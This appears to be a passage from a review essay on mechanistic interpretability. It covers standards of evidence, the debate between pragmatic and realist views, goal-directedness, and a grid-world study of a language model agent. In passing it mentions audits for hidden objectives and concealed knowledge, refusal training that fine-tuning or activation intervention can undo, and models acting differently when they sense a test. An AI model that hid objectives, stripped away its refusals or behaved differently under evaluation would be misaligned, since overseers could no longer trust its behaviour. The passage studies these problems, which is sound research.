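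A clean audit is harder to classify. In their discussion of prediction, Sharkey and colleagues include the claim that a model has no mechanism for deliberate misbehaviour. This placement makes sense because an auditor who clears a model is predicting how it will behave. An engineer who promises that a suppressed behaviour will not return makes much the same prediction. Sharkey and colleagues report that training a model to refuse harmful requests can be easy to undo, by further fine-tuning or by intervening on its activations, which suggests that the training left the underlying abilities in place. All these claims cover every route to the behaviour and every situation. The rows of the table are therefore less separate than they look, and a claim about every route often needs similar evidence whichever purpose it serves.

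Problems arise when researchers trust a finding or tool for one purpose because it worked for another. Activation-reading tools proved useful in audits of fine-tuned models, and developers now also use them to explain why a model acted as it did. Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit for this second use in their CHIVE test. They suggest that activations may not contain the causal information, in which case researchers would have to examine weights or circuits, or that current tools may fail to extract it.

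Karvonen and colleagues accept that their test is artificial, since anyone can learn the answer by running the edited prompt. But they point out that the tools matter most for questions nobody can check, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. The tools' failure on questions with known answers doesn't prove that they fail on questions nobody can check, but it removes a reason to trust them there.

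### Requirements from argument and from the cases

Several of the requirements follow from what the claims mean and don't depend on these experiments. The claim that a model has no harmful mechanism is false if it has even one. If either of two routes is enough to produce a behavior, blocking one leaves the other. A forecast based on a model's internals gives no reason to look inside the model if it is no more accurate than one based on watching its behavior. A confirmed lead is true even if it began as a coincidence.

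The cases show that these points often matter in practice. Backup routes turned up in the name-copying circuit of GPT-2, the maze agent and the model trained to please reward models, so a researcher who has found one route may not have found them all. In AuditBench, miss rates varied about fivefold between kinds of training. So far, activations have rarely beaten distances, transcripts and training records as a basis for forecasts when researchers have compared them.

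Two of these requirements have weaker support. The claim that mechanisms predict better than correlations when conditions change rests here mainly on one study of one language model, and that study did not include a capable reader as a baseline. The warning that random vectors are too lenient a control comes from one model in Eftekharizadeh's experiments. Refitting the cheese channels and the emotion vectors to scrambled labels would be an easy way to test it.

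## Whether usefulness is the right test of a finding

If the purpose of a study decides what a finding must show, perhaps a finding only has to serve that purpose and need not be true of the network. In the auditing game, for example, the SAE feature that led the fastest team to the revealing documents may have represented knowledge that the model was concealing, or only a topic that the prompt and the documents shared. The audit succeeded either way, and interpretability researchers disagree about how much it matters which explanation is correct.

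### Progress on tasks that matter

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It now picks problems that bear directly on whether highly capable AI turns out well, and measures progress on proxy tasks. A proxy task is a measurable stand-in for the real aim. For example, finding a planted objective can stand in for finding one that nobody planted. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda adds that the work should address safety problems on today's models. The team also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading a model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when these fail.

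The main argument for this policy is that without an outside test, a researcher can easily mistake a plausible story for an insight. Orgad and colleagues argue that practical applications provide evidence that an insight reflects the model rather than the method of analysis. They call interpretability work actionable if it informs decisions that people would not otherwise have made, towards aims outside interpretability, and they rate it by how precisely it specifies an action and how well that action has been tested. The advice to multiply the Sokoban network's kernels by 1.2 would score well on both criteria, but much of the field's work would not. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable.

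A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can say in advance what the most important discoveries will be good for. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years.

The pragmatists leave room for curiosity. Google DeepMind accepts exploratory projects if they have a time limit and end with a check on a proxy task. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a 2021 study that described some of a language model's layers as a kind of lookup table. The study recommended no specific action and would have scored poorly on Orgad and colleagues' own criteria when it appeared, but it helped inspire later methods for editing the facts a model has learned. Usefulness therefore seems a better test of a line of research over several years than of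 a single new finding.

### When success carries over

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is informative only if the reason for it also holds elsewhere. They point to edits that stop working when someone rephrases the prompt, and to SAE-based probes that fail on new kinds of data. They want researchers to state the estimand (the quantity that would answer their question), the intervention class (the manipulations they allow), and the equivalence class (the explanations their evidence cannot tell apart).

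In their refusal example, the three kinds of causal question have different estimands. Write h for the activations at some layer, and do(h = h′) for an experiment in which a researcher sets them to h′:

association: P(refusal | h) compared with P(refusal)

intervention: P(refusal | do(h = h′)) compared with P(refusal)

counterfactual: the h′ that would have made the model refuse one particular prompt that it answered

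Suppose that half of 1,000 prompts are harmful, and that a model refuses 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the rest. A feature h is on for exactly the harmful prompts. The model then refuses 90% of prompts when h is on and 50% overall, so h predicts refusal. h might cause the refusals, or an earlier layer might detect harm, switch h on and trigger refusal by a separate route. Both explanations predict the same 90% and 50%, so comparing these rates can't distinguish them, and they belong to the same equivalence class.

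An intervention distinguishes the two explanations. If a researcher switches h on for every prompt, refusals should rise to 90% under the first explanation and stay at 50% under the second.

Suppose they rise to 90%. The feature could still represent either harm or just alarming words such as "bomb", and if every harmful test prompt contains such words, tests on those prompts can't distinguish the two. Now suppose an engineer doubles h wherever it is active, and refusals of harmful prompts climb from 90% to 98%. This succeeds on the proxy task whichever of the two h represents. But if h represents alarming words, it is zero on a harmful request that avoids them, so doubling it changes nothing. Rerunning one such request with h switched on might produce a refusal, which would answer the counterfactual question for that prompt but wouldn't explain why h had been off.

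A pragmatist could rightly reply that the engineer only needs a better proxy task, one that includes disguised requests. But the engineer needs a reason to think of disguised requests rather than, say, longer ones, and listing the explanations not yet ruled out provides one.

The weakness of the causal position is that so far it has mostly explained problems that were already known. Joshi and colleagues describe their case studies as formalizing known caveats, and they list as an open question whether causal criteria can predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will work on. A few correct predictions of that kind would persuade more people than the causal vocabulary does. Joshi and colleagues also let the standard depend partly on the task. They think steering may require identifying only the group of dimensions that carries a concept, whereas editing a model's knowledge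 requires identifying the individual dimensions.

### A true account to match

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that an explanation has a target that exists whether or not anyone has a use for it. They call this target the "ur-explanation", the ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. An explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. They contrast ontic explanations, which refer to things present in the system, with epistemic ones, which help people predict or understand its behaviour but may refer to things that are not there. A useful rule of thumb can be epistemic, in which case they don't count it as mechanistic interpretability, though they don't call it worthless.

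*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute that supports this position. Two studies gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third found that both were partly right and that they could not be compared directly because their methods differed. The explanations could be partly wrong without anyone having tried to use them, which makes sense only if there was something for them to be wrong about.

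But truth alone is too easy a standard. A network's weights describe it completely and exactly, yet they explain almost nothing. An explanation has to leave things out, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that what it may leave out depends on what people want it for. A crude edit requires a less precise explanation than a guarantee does, and people also have to choose how to measure precision. An explanation for any purpose must still be accurate in what it includes.

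They also argue that the ur-explanation is unique, whereas Joshi and colleagues hold that the evidence narrows the candidates only to an equivalence class. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. The two positions can be reconciled, because a realist can accept that present methods cannot distinguish two explanations and still hold that one of them is false.

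### Doubts about goals themselves

A further difficulty is that there may be no fact about which goal an agent has. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* examines a behavioural measure on which an agent pursues a goal to the extent that we can predict its actions by assuming it optimizes for that goal. In a maze without cheese, every path is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so we cannot tell from its wandering whether it wants any. If there is cheese, the mouse may want cheese in general, that particular piece, or an end to its hunger.

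Looking inside a system may not settle the matter either. Two networks can implement the same goal in different ways, and a mouse that reliably finds cheese may represent only "something yellow". The paper illustrates the problem with up to 1,000 small linear networks, each trained on one of two tasks. Classifiers trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned did no better than chance. The paper concludes that measures of goal-directedness describe only how well a modelling framework fits a system.

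The experiment only weakly supports such a broad conclusion. Its small networks sorted data points and did not pursue goals over time. The classifiers were given raw weights, whereas most studies of agents use activations recorded in known situations. The paper acknowledges that the failure may be due to the kind of classifier. In Sokoban, researchers found similar planning channels each time they repeated their search in networks trained from different starting points.

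The argument about cheese and hunger is stronger, but experiments can narrow the options. A researcher can offer the mouse white cheese and a yellow block. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes an older test from animal psychology called devaluation. Experimenters make an outcome stop being rewarding, for instance by moving the water in a maze. If a rat with little training then stops going to the old place, that counts as evidence of a goal rather than a habit.

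Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Abel and Ho point out that different numbers can express the same preferences. An agent that values cheese at 1 and the corner at 0 makes the same choices, even between gambles, as one that values them at 5 and 3, because the second scale is twice the first plus 3. Researchers therefore don't need to find out which scale the network uses. The form of the goal matters more. Abel and Ho cite a proof that some ways of dividing an agent's strategies into good and bad cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the latest state, so failing to find such a reward would not show that the agent has no goal.

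Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise a different doubt, about the checklists researchers often use to identify a representation as a belief, desire or intention. A belief, for example, should be mostly accurate, fit with other beliefs, apply across subjects and guide behaviour. They argue that mere acceptance could pass the same tests. To accept something is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it, and acceptance varies with what is at stake. Suppose the delivery robot's network represents the corridor as clear. If making collisions more serious changes that representation while the evidence stays the same, it looks more like acceptance than belief. Researchers could not distinguish the two using a probe trained at only one level of risk.

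They borrow an example from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. They conclude that researchers should start by studying behaviour across many settings, varying the prompt, the available tools and the conversation so far.

This is good advice, but it is a reason to test varied situations more than a reason to study behaviour instead of internals, since a researcher could vary the stakes and read the activations each time. Behavioural evidence is also less reliable if a model acts differently when it detects signs of a test, as it may. Friedman and Duede mention this problem but don't solve it. They don't reject mechanistic work, only the claim that it is the largest part of the story.

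### A language model in grid worlds

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence. GPT-OSS-20B receives a text drawing of a grid with walls and has to reach a goal square one move at a time. The researchers generated ten grids for each combination of five sizes and six wall densities, and ran the model ten times on each.

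The model's share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on 7 × 7 grids to 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, transposing it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. In these tests, the model behaved like an agent that pursues the goal square and does worse on harder grids.

The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. Its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it "wants" keys.

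A probe with a hidden layer, applied to the network's activations, correctly identified the contents of about 70% of squares. On 11 × 11 grids, its accuracy reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but often got walls wrong.

The researchers used these maps to ask whether the model's mistakes made sense given what it appeared to believe. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one, but some of these matches could be luck. On an open grid with the goal diagonally ahead, two of the four moves are optimal, so a wrong move could be right on a map with random errors about half the time. The model made no mistakes on grids without inner walls. On the next most open grids, 88.4% of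 its wrong moves were right on the decoded map, well above half, but in the densest mazes only 37.4% were. Mistaken beliefs therefore explain errors on fairly open grids better than errors in mazes.

The activations also contained some information about the model's planned moves. Using activations from after the model had reasoned in writing, a decoder predicted the next move with 66.5% accuracy, compared with 41.5% before the reasoning and 25% for guessing. Activations from before the reasoning were more informative about the first five moves together, but the decoder got all five right in only 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Reasoning seems to make the activations more informative about the next move but less informative about the longer route.

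None of this establishes that the model uses the decoded map. When the researchers patched activations in a single layer, at the kind of positions where the probes had read the map, the model's moves did not change. Patching changed the moves only when it was applied across all layers at once, and only at the grid tokens or just before the answer. The researchers leave open whether the decoded map affects the model's moves.

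The study answers part of the sceptics' challenge. Behaviour revealed that the model was drawn to the key, which no probe had tested for, and the decoded maps offered an explanation for some errors that would have been ambiguous from behaviour alone. But the prompt supplied the goal, and the "goal" probe decodes the location of a square, which, as with the maze agent's channels, is closer to a belief than to a motive.

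### Useful but false

The positions are closer than their slogans make them sound. Orgad and colleagues keep mechanistic faithfulness among their criteria, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that how precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Still, Barez and colleagues list pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as separate research orientations. One real disagreement is about explanations that work but are wrong.

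The feature from the auditing game is a good test case. Using the vocabulary of Joshi and colleagues, we can separate two claims about it. "Looking up this feature led to the documents" is true and useful. "This feature reveals what the model is concealing" may be false, and the success of the audit does not make it true. Separating these claims is better than taking a purely pragmatic view, on which the feature was a finding because it led to the documents, or a realist view, on which the account of hidden knowledge was not a finding if it were false, whatever it led to.

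The false claim does harm when someone relies on it elsewhere. An auditor who believed it might expect the same method to expose an objective that no document describes. A test of usefulness alone would not reveal the error until that audit failed, and an auditor of an ordinary model might never learn of the failure.

Usefulness can still be evidence of truth, but its strength depends on how likely the same success would be under other accounts. Suppose two accounts of a network seem equally likely, and a planned edit has a 90% chance of working if the first is true. If the edit has an 80% chance of working under the second account, success raises the probability of the first only from 50% to 53%. If that chance is 10%, success raises the probability of the first to 90%. The repair of the Sokoban network on large boards is closer to the 10% case, because it followed from a specific diagnosis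 that plans fade with distance. Eftekharizadeh's steering result is closer to the 80% case, because directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced most of the effect.

### Standards chosen after the result

Judging findings by their purpose may also tempt researchers to change the purpose after seeing the results. A researcher who fails to explain a circuit may notice that editing it changes behaviour, and publish the work as a successful way to control behaviour. If a worthless finding has a 5% chance of passing any one test, and the researcher can choose among ten independent tests after seeing the results, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

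Researchers can legitimately change their purpose. Many good discoveries are by-products, and Google DeepMind's advice to end an exploratory project with a proxy task assumes that researchers may choose the task late. But they should choose it before they know how the finding performs on it, and then test the finding on fresh data, because the result that suggested the new purpose can't also confirm that the finding serves it. Recording predictions before an experiment, as Turner usually did in the maze project, is a similar precaution that takes little effort.

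Under all three positions, researchers can still be tempted to choose a standard that favors their result. A pragmatist can pick a proxy task that makes the result look good, a realist can pick a level of precision that does the same, and somebody who follows Joshi and colleagues can define the estimand to fit the experiment already done. The important thing is to have a dated record of which claim came first.

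### Continuous review

Lan and colleagues propose keeping such records on a shared platform, where anyone could attach failed replications, small corrections and doubts to a published claim at any time. Much of this knowledge never reaches a paper and is scattered over forum threads, social media and private messages. The platform would complement peer review, and contributors would get public credit for work that now does little for their careers.

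The maze study shows why this is needed, because someone who read only its paper would not know that the supervisor disagrees, in a follow-up post, about how maze size affects retargeting.

The platform would also host guidelines, such as testing a method on scrambled labels or reporting negative cases, that researchers can revise as evidence comes in. Lan and colleagues cite precedents including reporting rules for gene-expression experiments and a system for grading the certainty of medical evidence. They want the guidelines to be minimal and warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

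The most ambitious component would trace each claim to the assumptions, experiments and other claims it depends on. If one of these turned out false, the system would lower its estimate of every claim that relied on it and alert the people following those claims. AI agents could do much of the tracing, with people checking the results. The system could also record whether a hypothesis came before or after the data.

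Lan and colleagues argue that practical success is not enough, because somebody still has to define what it means for a model to "steer well" and check later whether the benchmark resembled the conditions in which people used the model. If it did not, researchers should retest the method on benchmarks that do.

The proposal is untested, and the platform has no active users yet. Revisable guidelines could also bring back the problem of standards chosen after the result, if researchers could loosen a rule that their own work had failed. Keeping dated versions, and judging each study by both the version in force when it began and the latest one, would make such changes visible. For the feature in the auditing game, tracing would allow each claim to be judged separately, which an overall verdict cannot do. Semantic search found the same documents without the model's activations, so the system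 would mark down the claim about concealed knowledge but not the claim that the feature led to the documents.
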